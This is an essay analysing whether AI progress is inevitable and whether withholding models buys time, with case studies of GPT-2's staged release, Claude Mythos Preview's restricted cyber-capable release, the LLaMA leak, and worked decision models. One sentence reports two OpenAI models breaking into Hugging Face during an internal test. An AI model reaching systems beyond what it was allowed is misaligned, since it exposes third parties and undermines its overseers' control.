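Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, but few duplicates are that close. In most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases, the duplicates fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. In a passage that *Revolutions in Chemistry* quotes, Merton allows even discoveries "far removed from one another in calendrical time" to count as nearly simultaneous, depending on the state of knowledge in the societies that made them. That definition may be good for studying how science works, but a list built on it can't show that an invention would have come at about the same date without a particular inventor.

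Potter also asked an AI model to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. In the results that (Roughly) Daily reproduces, all 60 inventions made after 1900 appeared within 50 years of when they would have been straightforward to make, and 75% appeared within 10 years. Potter admits that these are an AI's best guesses. If they are roughly right, modern inventors don't leave opportunities unused for long, which supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. Still, ten years is a long time when preparing for a dangerous technology.

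The wait for a discovery also depends on how many people are looking for it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which are poorly understood because we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. If funders support very few teams, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" within a given period. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem and each has an independent 5% chance per year of solving it (invented figures). Somebody will solve it eventually as long as any team continues, but the average wait depends on how many do. With all ten, it is 1/(1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 2.5 years. If one team stops, the wait grows by about two and a half months, and if eight stop, it grows to more than ten years.

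Barnett and colleagues give one example from AI. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. That gap is short, but people's decisions also affected when the prerequisites arrived. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago argues that Google gave up profit by publishing its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began with donors who expected no return.

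*Progression of the Inevitable* observes that proving history follows a fixed path would require running it more than once. The closest substitute is to compare isolated societies, which develop differently in some ways and alike in others. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, although handcarts would have worked without draught animals. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists had trouble getting journals from enemy countries. It found that research topics on the two sides drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet scientists had studied extensively.

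### Technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that progressed much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on early genetic engineering. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Some technologies are delayed even though nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

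AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has studied such cases in more detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on case studies of nuclear power, human challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers) and geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate). The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

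These collections have the reverse of Ogburn and Thomas's problem, because the researchers chose cases in which somebody held back. Nobody can be sure what an unused technology would have been worth. The incentives also differ from those in AI. A country that delays a strep vaccine doesn't lose a war or a market to its rivals, and a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. An AI developer can sell its product within months and keep the revenue.

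In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained why this difference matters. He argues that economic and military competition can leave societies with few choices, and with fewer where competition is more severe. He also thinks people can be right to see determinism at a large scale and choice at a small one. On this account, vaccines and geoengineering are weak evidence that the world could give up AI for good, since competition over AI between companies and between states is much harsher. But Dafoe's account doesn't imply that competition determines what one company builds in a given year.

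Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Several countries built them, as Barnett and colleagues say, but most have not, and Grace counts non-proliferation as an impressive case of coordination. AI also differs from the AI Impacts cases in a way that favours restraint, because a catastrophe could harm the people who caused it. Grace argues that if a system would probably destroy the world, its makers have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. This would deter them only if they believed in the danger. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than its spread, because other countries can copy a technology more easily once it exists.

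Drago objects that the rule about overwhelming advantages is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that its advantage wasn't decisive. They could meet this objection by estimating the advantage before they know whether anyone will build the technology. Barnett and colleagues do at least give a reason in the case of cloning, which is that its competitive benefits would take decades or even centuries to appear, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks cloning shows that people can renounce AI permanently. But it is compatible with delaying AI for a generation, and Grace criticises treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

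### Arrival, date and form

Barnett and colleagues have a good case that AI able to do most jobs will arrive eventually, if it is technically possible. Many teams are pursuing it and know how valuable it would be, and inventors most often duplicate each other's work under those conditions. None of the cases of restraint is a clear example of people permanently giving up a technology that offered comparable incentives.

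The case for a fixed date is much weaker. The essay concedes that barriers can "delay the inevitable", and it ends with a job advertisement for engineers who want to accelerate automation. Drago replies that someone who truly believes an outcome is inevitable needn't do anything to bring it about. That objection is unfair if the essay claims only that automation will come eventually, since someone can consistently believe that and work to bring it about sooner. But then the engineers' work makes a difference, and they can't excuse its effects by saying the same things would have happened anyway.

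People can probably influence the form as well, at least for a while. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and Drago thinks a similar effort could keep AI that assists workers competitive with AI that replaces them. The cleaning example is a reason to expect replacement to be cheaper in the long run, but it doesn't show when that would happen. Automation by itself also wouldn't determine who benefits. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author accepts a different version of technological determinism, argues that people won't necessarily live well under a government that no longer depends on their work.

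### The case for going faster

None of this shows that speeding up automation would be harmful, and Barnett and colleagues argue separately that it would be good. They expect material abundance, unprecedented invention, and cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. Grace, who wants people to take slowing down seriously, acknowledges that a delay might make little difference to posterity but could mean that people alive now die just before the cures come.

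This argument presupposes that people can change the date. If full automation would arrive in the same year regardless, hurrying would save nobody. If hurrying brings it forward by a year, it also takes away a year of preparation. Let B be the benefit of one extra year of full automation, L the loss if the transition goes badly, and Δp the amount by which arriving a year earlier raises the probability of a bad transition. Then hurrying by a year is worthwhile if

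B > Δp × L.

If L is a hundred times B, a one-percentage-point rise in the probability cancels the whole gain. The essay says the benefits will likely far exceed the costs, but it doesn't estimate how the risk changes with the date. Δp could be negative, since some of the people Grace responds to think faster work now would make later progress smoother and therefore safer. Drago gives a reason to think it is positive. Companies' incentive to build AI that assists workers is strongest while ordinary people are still powerful consumers, and if automation puts enough of them out of work before such AI is built, it may become too expensive to compete.

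## Holding back a model others will soon match: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody has tested the effect of delaying full automation by a year, but developers have held back individual models, and we can compare when they could have released them with when somebody else released something similar. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use it to write deceptive text. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. In both cases critics objected that others would soon have something similar, which turned out to be true.

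### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" and released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million-parameter version on August 20, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019). The full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, followed on November 5.

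Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI see what people did with a smaller model before releasing a larger one. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a research partner's findings could change that plan.

It was clear early on that others could build GPT-2. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) noted that OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and that GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Multiplying the earlier model's training compute by ten gives about 80 processor-months, which many universities and companies could afford.

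Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size by June and intended to release it, but decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The model wrote much worse than GPT-2, so some commenters called the decision purely symbolic. Leahy replied that releasing even a weak model might help someone build a better one. But Leahy's main reason was to set a precedent, in the belief that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous and researchers would need a habit of caution before then.

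On August 22, six months after OpenAI's announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had adapted other researchers' public code and used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. They reason that since two students had managed it, many other people could too, and that a public model would at least help researchers learn to detect machine-written text.

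This argument assumes that because others could have released such a model, they would have. Replaceability depends on how many people would have done so, and when. OpenAI released its own model eleven weeks after the students released theirs, so unless the students affected OpenAI's plans, they brought a public model of that size forward by at most eleven weeks. That is a fairly good defence of what they did. The argument is weaker as a criticism of OpenAI, whose restraint had kept such a model from the public for six months before the students' release.

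### Was withholding GPT-2 pointless?

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports what OpenAI's researchers observed over nine months. They found that people considered GPT-2's writing convincing, that the model could be adapted for misuse, and that machine-written text was hard to detect. They had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

People who call the episode pointless may mean that GPT-2 was harmless, or that it was harmful but OpenAI couldn't keep it from the public. Only the second complaint is an inevitability argument. OpenAI's finding on misuse supports the first, though not conclusively, because the largest model wasn't available to misuse for most of those nine months. The 774-million-parameter version is better evidence. In a survey that OpenAI described in November, readers gave its writing a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, against 6.91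 for the full model. The smaller model had been public for eleven weeks with no known serious abuse, so releasing the full model probably added little risk.

As for the second complaint, the delay was real but short. If GPT-2 had been dangerous, six months might have been very valuable to the people who had to respond. Because GPT-2 was fairly harmless, the episode is weak evidence of how valuable a delay is when the stakes are high.

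By November, OpenAI no longer claimed to be keeping the capability from anyone. It acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had stuck to the schedule to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. Like Leahy's reason, this one could hold even if GPT-2 was harmless and easy to copy. But it depends on later developers learning something from the example, which is much harder to check.

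### Publishing a result, a method or the weights

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published a paper describing how the model worked and what it could do. Each kind of publication helps a rival by a different amount. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival would need 18 months to build a certain model but wouldn't think it worth trying for another year. If the first developer says nothing, the rival finishes in month 30. If the developer announces only the result, the rival learns that the model is possible, starts at once, and finishes in month 18. A paper explaining the method might spare the rival six months of failed experiments, so it finishes in month 12. If the developer releases the weights, the rival has the model immediately.

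So a developer that announces a model but withholds everything else gains 18 months compared with releasing the weights and loses 12 months compared with staying silent. Developers who describe their restraint are usually thinking of the first comparison. But staying silent also prevents people from preparing for the capability, because they don't know about it.

The best evidence on real delays concerns GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Cottier (2022), *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied GPT-3 and eight similar models. According to a summary from Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that hosted the project, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within 7 months, but it took 23 months before Meta completed and shared an equally good one, OPT-175B. This was the first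 successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, and Meta gave it only to researchers who applied.

Replication had become much cheaper in the meantime. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including trial runs and earlier experiments, the estimates rise to about $49 million and $6 million. GPT-3 had a core team of 25 people, and OPT-175B had 11. Computing power was the main barrier for everyone who tried, so as it became cheaper, more organisations could have taken OpenAI's place. A developer therefore tends to become easier to replace over time, and an inevitability argument that is unsound when a model is finished may become sound within two years.

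Cottier estimated how publication affected these dates by looking at who built each model, what resources they had and what they could have learned from earlier work, and then judging what would have happened without a given publication. OpenAI had waited before publishing on GPT-3, and DeepMind before publishing on Gopher, partly to postpone wide access until people understood the potential harms better. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, because GPT-3 made such an impression and the Gopher paper contained further lessons about training. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do and freely available software tools sped up other developers.

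Before OPT-175B, most organisations that had a model like GPT-3 had developed it through their own incremental research rather than by copying OpenAI's model exactly. This suggests that knowing GPT-3's results helped them a lot, even without a complete recipe. But they also had the published method, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

Nine models from one period are a small sample, and nobody can test what would have happened without the GPT-3 paper. Companies also don't always reveal what they have trained. Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI to found Anthropic and could have matched the model privately long before any outsider knew. The dates therefore show when a capability had certainly spread, but it may have spread earlier. Cottier also expected some of the conclusions to change for later models.

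### How "someone will" can come true by mistake

Leahy, OpenAI, and Gokaslan and Cohen each decided separately whether to release a model of roughly the same size. The public got such a model as soon as the first of them decided to release one that worked. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation, in which several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good, because the person with the most favourable estimate of its value decides for the whole group.

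*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) introduces the curse by comparing it to an auction. The winner is the person who valued the item most, and may well have overvalued it.

Suppose that releasing a model would do 1 unit of net harm, and that each developer estimates the net effect with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1 unit (invented figures again). A developer releases if its estimate comes out positive. A single developer then releases by mistake with probability p = 0.16. With n developers making independent errors, the probability that at least one does so is

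1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is about 58% for five developers and about 97% for twenty. None of them is selfish or reckless, and most judge the release correctly.

In such a case, "someone will release it anyway" is an accurate forecast, and an estimate of marginal risk has to include it, since a mistaken release does as much damage as any other. But the forecast is not evidence that releasing is a good idea, because it would be just as accurate if the release were a disaster. A developer that is more enthusiastic than its peers also has a reason to distrust its own estimate, because it may be the "someone" the others are predicting.

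Developers can correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimated benefit before they release. If each of the five releases only when its estimate is above about 0.8 units, the chance of a mistaken release falls back to 16%. If the release would do 1 unit of good, at least one of the five still goes ahead about 98% of the time. The correction works less well if the developers' errors are correlated, as they may well be when developers read the same research.

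They can also talk to one another first, adopt a procedure for deciding as a group, or defer to the others' judgement, as Effective Altruism Concepts suggests. Leahy's change of mind after a few days of conversation is a small example. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that societies owe a great deal to people who didn't wait for agreement, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a good objection to a general rule of deference, but a weaker one to caution about irreversible steps, because a developer that wrongly waits can still release next month.

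### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike were among about 50 initial partners.

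*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, explains why the company limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasoned that AI was improving so fast that other models would eventually have the same ability, and that malicious users would get hold of those models. It limited the release to give defenders a head start. This argument treats inevitability as a reason to prepare. It is consistent because Anthropic expected the ability to spread, and to reach less careful people, later than if it had released the model to everyone in April.

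Holding a model back provides a head start only if the model is ahead of others. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

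The 7 months apply mainly to exploiting flaws that somebody has already found. Epoch AI was much less sure about finding them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but people were also searching harder because Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could find many of the same bugs without such models. Withholding the model therefore probably denied attackers more help with exploiting flaws than with finding them.

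### How long the lead lasted

Being 7 months ahead of trend means that, at the usual pace of progress, the best models would have reached the same level around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. This is a useful first guess at the lead time, but a trend line can't show which company will reach that level next or whom it will give access to its model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
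|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| June 2 | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | The general public, with safeguards |
| By June 23 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beats Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | Registered organisations |
| Around the end of August | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | Anyone |

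The lead lasted less than three months if it ended when another company had a comparable model. Anthropic chose to end part of it by releasing Fable 5 to general customers after two months, though with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. For an attacker who wanted to work without a company's supervision, the important date is when the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, almost five months after the announcement.

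Other measurements fit this fairly well. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Someone using the 2025 figures in April would have expected an open equivalent between October and February, and so would have overestimated the time available by at least a month.

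Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that freely available models had closed the gap. The argument was a response to GLM-5.2. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that security researchers had found GLM-5.2 to be on par with Mythos in some bug-finding tests. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. So in June the argument was sound only for some kinds of bug-finding and otherwise premature. It was much stronger by September, when Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived".

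Z.ai also held its model back, publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights. Anthropic's example may have influenced the delay, but nobody has shown that it did. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, judged that the released model lacked meaningful safeguards.

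All of these lead times compare the limited release with an unrestricted one in April. People who think Anthropic shouldn't have built the model need a different baseline, in which somebody else reaches the same level later and rivals don't learn from an April announcement that it is possible. OpenAI probably needed little encouragement, since GPT-5.5 was already close to an early version of Mythos Preview. Still, Project Glasswing can't be credited with five months of safety on that baseline. Anthropic's defenders would have to argue that a careful company got there first and warned people, which a less careful one might not have done.

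### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to having people verify, disclose and patch them.

This changes how much the lead time helped. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws in the first month and can repair 200 a month (invented figures). A five-month head start then protects users from 1,000 of them. Repairing twice as fast would protect users from another 1,000, but finding twice as many flaws would not increase the total. Better choices about what to repair first would also help. Mythos Preview may have been most useful for making those choices, since Epoch AI thinks it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

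A security fix also protects only the people who install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that AI can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive the update. So some of the head start has to be used for distributing updates as well as writing them.

In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. As with GPT-2, the absence of reported attacks is some evidence that the danger was smaller than claimed, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used. We would also expect this absence if the early repairs had gone to the most dangerous flaws.

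Critics of Project Glasswing object to who got the head start. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers gained a nearly-frontier open model in June while most defenders still had no access to Mythos. ORF Middle East, a think tank, wrote after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data, during an internal test in July. It argues that nobody choosing a few hundred organisations to approve can predict who will be attacked next. In its view, restriction has moved the frontier of open models to China without reducing attacks, and most countries and companies may have to build their defences on those models for now.

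The critics are right that defenders outside the programme gained much less from the delay. They benefited when a partner repaired software they also used, but they couldn't check their own systems with the model. Admitting more of them would have helped, but it would also have raised the chance of admitting an attacker. That risk becomes easier to justify as the lead runs out, because keeping the old model from honest users protects very little once attackers can download an equivalent. Anthropic widened access on October 6, about five weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, with three tiers that security professionals can apply for. The tiers also cover its newer models, and the case for restricting access still holds for any that are ahead of what attackers can download.

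## The LLaMA leak and what can still be changed after weights are public

Anthropic could widen access to Mythos Preview in stages because the weights stayed on its servers. Meta lost that kind of control over its language model LLaMA in about a week. It announced the model on February 24, 2023, and said it would approve researchers' access to the weights case by case. On March 3, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread by torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users. CyberScoop reported that someone had asked for the link to be added to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

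Meta kept its release strategy after the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness" (Nellis, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, 2023). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal disagreed, and in June they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'*, 2023).

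On July 18 Meta released the weights of a successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, and most companies could use them commercially. The earlier leak did not make this release inevitable, because Llama 2 was a new model, trained on about 40% more text, and the leaked weights did not give the public access to it.

### "It's too late"

Schneier and Waldo (2023) argued in *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter* that the leak had ended control of the technology. They wrote in May that it was "no longer possible to regulate the technology" by deciding what research people may do, because too many researchers were doing too many things in too many countries. Large companies might pull their models back from the open-source community, they wrote, but "it's too late." They thought governments could still regulate how people used the models or offer incentives for good uses.

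Their own evidence suggests the argument covers less than they thought. They report that training a new model took tens of thousands of machines and millions of dollars, but that anyone could now customise an existing one in a few hours on a mid-priced laptop. The leak made customisation almost impossible to control, but it did little to help anyone train a new model. They also concede that open-source communities are not very good at original innovations, though they are overwhelming once they pick one up. *Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) similarly found that an actor's access to inputs determines what kind of project it can take on.

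So a company with a stronger model could still keep it from the public for a while. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Schneier and Waldo were right about models of LLaMA's strength, since other developers had independently released several by May, but their argument fails for models that only a few companies could afford to train.

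### What the leak left open

After March 3 nobody could make the existing copies disappear, but how much harm those copies did still depended on what people did next.

At first, LLaMA was hard to use. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* quotes Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research laboratory EleutherAI, as saying that most people didn't own the hardware to run the largest version. By the end of May, according to Schneier and Waldo, people had shrunk such models enough to run them on a laptop. The leaked model also lacked instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, as a Google engineer noted in a memo published in SemiAnalysis' *Google We Have No Moat*. Other people soon added this training. Both changes made the weights useful to more people, for both good and harmful purposes.

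Researchers at Stanford built one of the tuned versions, a chatbot called Alpaca, and took it down shortly after release because it gave incorrect information. The senators' letter (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) mentions this and also notes that people used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Closing the chatbot removed an easy way for people without technical skills to use the leaked files, but it did not affect the files themselves.

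Restricting hosting is a more general version of the same approach. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people who want a dangerous open model have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both. The LLaMA torrents are a counterexample to the claim about platforms. The claim about cloud servers is stronger for very large models, because few people own enough hardware to run one. US law would still miss foreign hosts, as MacCarthy acknowledges, and well-funded attackers could buy their own machines, but a restriction can reduce misuse without stopping everyone.

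People could also still change society's defences. *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by AI as Normal Technology in March 2023, argued that disinformation was already very cheap to write, so cheaper text would not remove the main obstacle to spreading it. If that is right, the obstacle remained after the leak, and people could strengthen it. The article also noted that only slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been public for years. This is a good reason to think the leak itself added little harm, but it depends on a comparison with other available models, not on whether LLaMA could be recalled.

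As newer models appear, a leaked one matters less in relative terms. Suppose people use it to cause 10 units of harm a year, and two years later they use newer models to cause another 90. The old model's share of the harm has fallen from 100% to 10%, but it still causes 10 units a year. That amount could grow if cheaper hardware lets more people run the model. It will shrink if attackers switch to better models, but they can switch only if they can get those models. A developer therefore can't consistently dismiss an old leak because stronger weights are now public, and then defend publishing those stronger weights because the old ones had already leaked.

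### The value of waiting

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why irreversibility is a reason to wait when nobody has taken the step yet. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* studies the same kind of choice. Both papers show that someone who compares only average costs and benefits will take irreversible steps too readily, because that comparison ignores what they could learn by waiting. This holds even for people who are not averse to risk.

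Suppose that releasing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 10, with a 20% chance of also causing a harm of 40. Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, so it looks worthwhile. Waiting six months would lose 2 of the benefit but reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then release it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The table adds two variations. All the figures are invented.

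| Choice | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Release now, with the power to recall | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Wait, but a rival releases just before the wait ends | 8 | −32 | 0 |

In the recall row, the danger becomes known after six months and the developer withdraws the model before any harm occurs, keeping the 2 units of benefit from those months. A developer that can do this should release at once. In this example, the only reason to wait is that the developer cannot take the weights back.

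In general, let B be the benefit, H the possible harm, p its probability and c the benefit lost by waiting. Waiting is better than releasing now if

p(H − B) > (1 − p)c.

With the figures above, the left side is 6 and the right side is 1.6. Waiting would still be better if it reduced the 10 units of benefit by up to 7.5.

The example assumes that waiting always reveals the danger. If tests detect a dangerous model with probability s and never flag a safe one as dangerous, waiting is worth 6.4s, which beats releasing now if s is above about 0.31. So even fairly poor tests can justify a delay, but if nobody tests the model during the delay, waiting is worth nothing and the developer would do better to release at once.

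### When a rival won't wait

In the last row of the table, waiting loses its advantage because a rival will publish equivalent weights during the six months. The harm then occurs whether or not the first developer waits, and the public gets the benefits later. Waiting is at best as good as releasing now, and only if the rival publishes almost immediately. The case for delay therefore depends on a counterfactual too. If the rival publishes with probability r, waiting is worth 6.4(1 − r), which is still more than 2 unless r is above about 0.69.

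An American developer deciding whether to publish weights in mid-July 2026 would have had good information about whether similar weights would soon be public. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17 and planned to release the weights by July 27. A developer whose model was no more dangerous than K3 had little to gain from waiting six months, but one with a more capable model could not treat K3 as equivalent.

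People can easily overstate how closely an open model matches a closed one. *Beyond the Binary* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company kept closed and flagged as possibly helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek's open R1 model, which scored higher on an aggregate of capability benchmarks. The comparison challenges Anthropic's caution, but an aggregate score doesn't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The report notes that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk. To show that delaying a release is pointless, a developer has to compare the models' dangerous abilities directly, as OpenAI tried to do before it released gpt-oss in 2025.

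### Withholding can be irreversible too

Some benefits lost by waiting can never be recovered, such as treatments for patients who die in the meantime. The 2 units lost in the example are meant to include these losses, but 2 may be far too low.

The risk of concentrated power complicates the case for delaying release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI also signed, accepts that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models are dangerous too, because intruders can breach them, the models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them leaves critical technology in a few companies' hands. If those companies entrenched themselves while their models were closed, opening the models later might not restore competition.

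Waiting was ahead by 4.4 units in the example. A 10% chance that the delay would cause a lasting loss of 44 units would cancel that advantage. So each side needs to estimate how likely and how bad the permanent effects of the other's preferred choice would be, not just point out that it has them.

The strength of this objection depends largely on the length of the delay. One developer seems unlikely to entrench a monopoly by testing a model for a month, especially while others keep publishing theirs. The objection is much more serious against a policy of never releasing strong models. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers instead, in which developers make models more open as they demonstrate more safety. It suggests that government AI safety institutes set the risk thresholds and test models against specific threats, and that developers could present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed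 argument that a system meets a defined standard. The tiers would do little if only some developers accepted them, and the report acknowledges that current efforts are voluntary.

### Should the US government review open weights?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order for voluntary government vetting of the most capable AI models (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The resulting framework, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described on August 4, provided for a 30-day review before release, covered only closed models, and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and had not done so by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

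The exemption for open models soon looked less settled. On August 5, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they might add open models later. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

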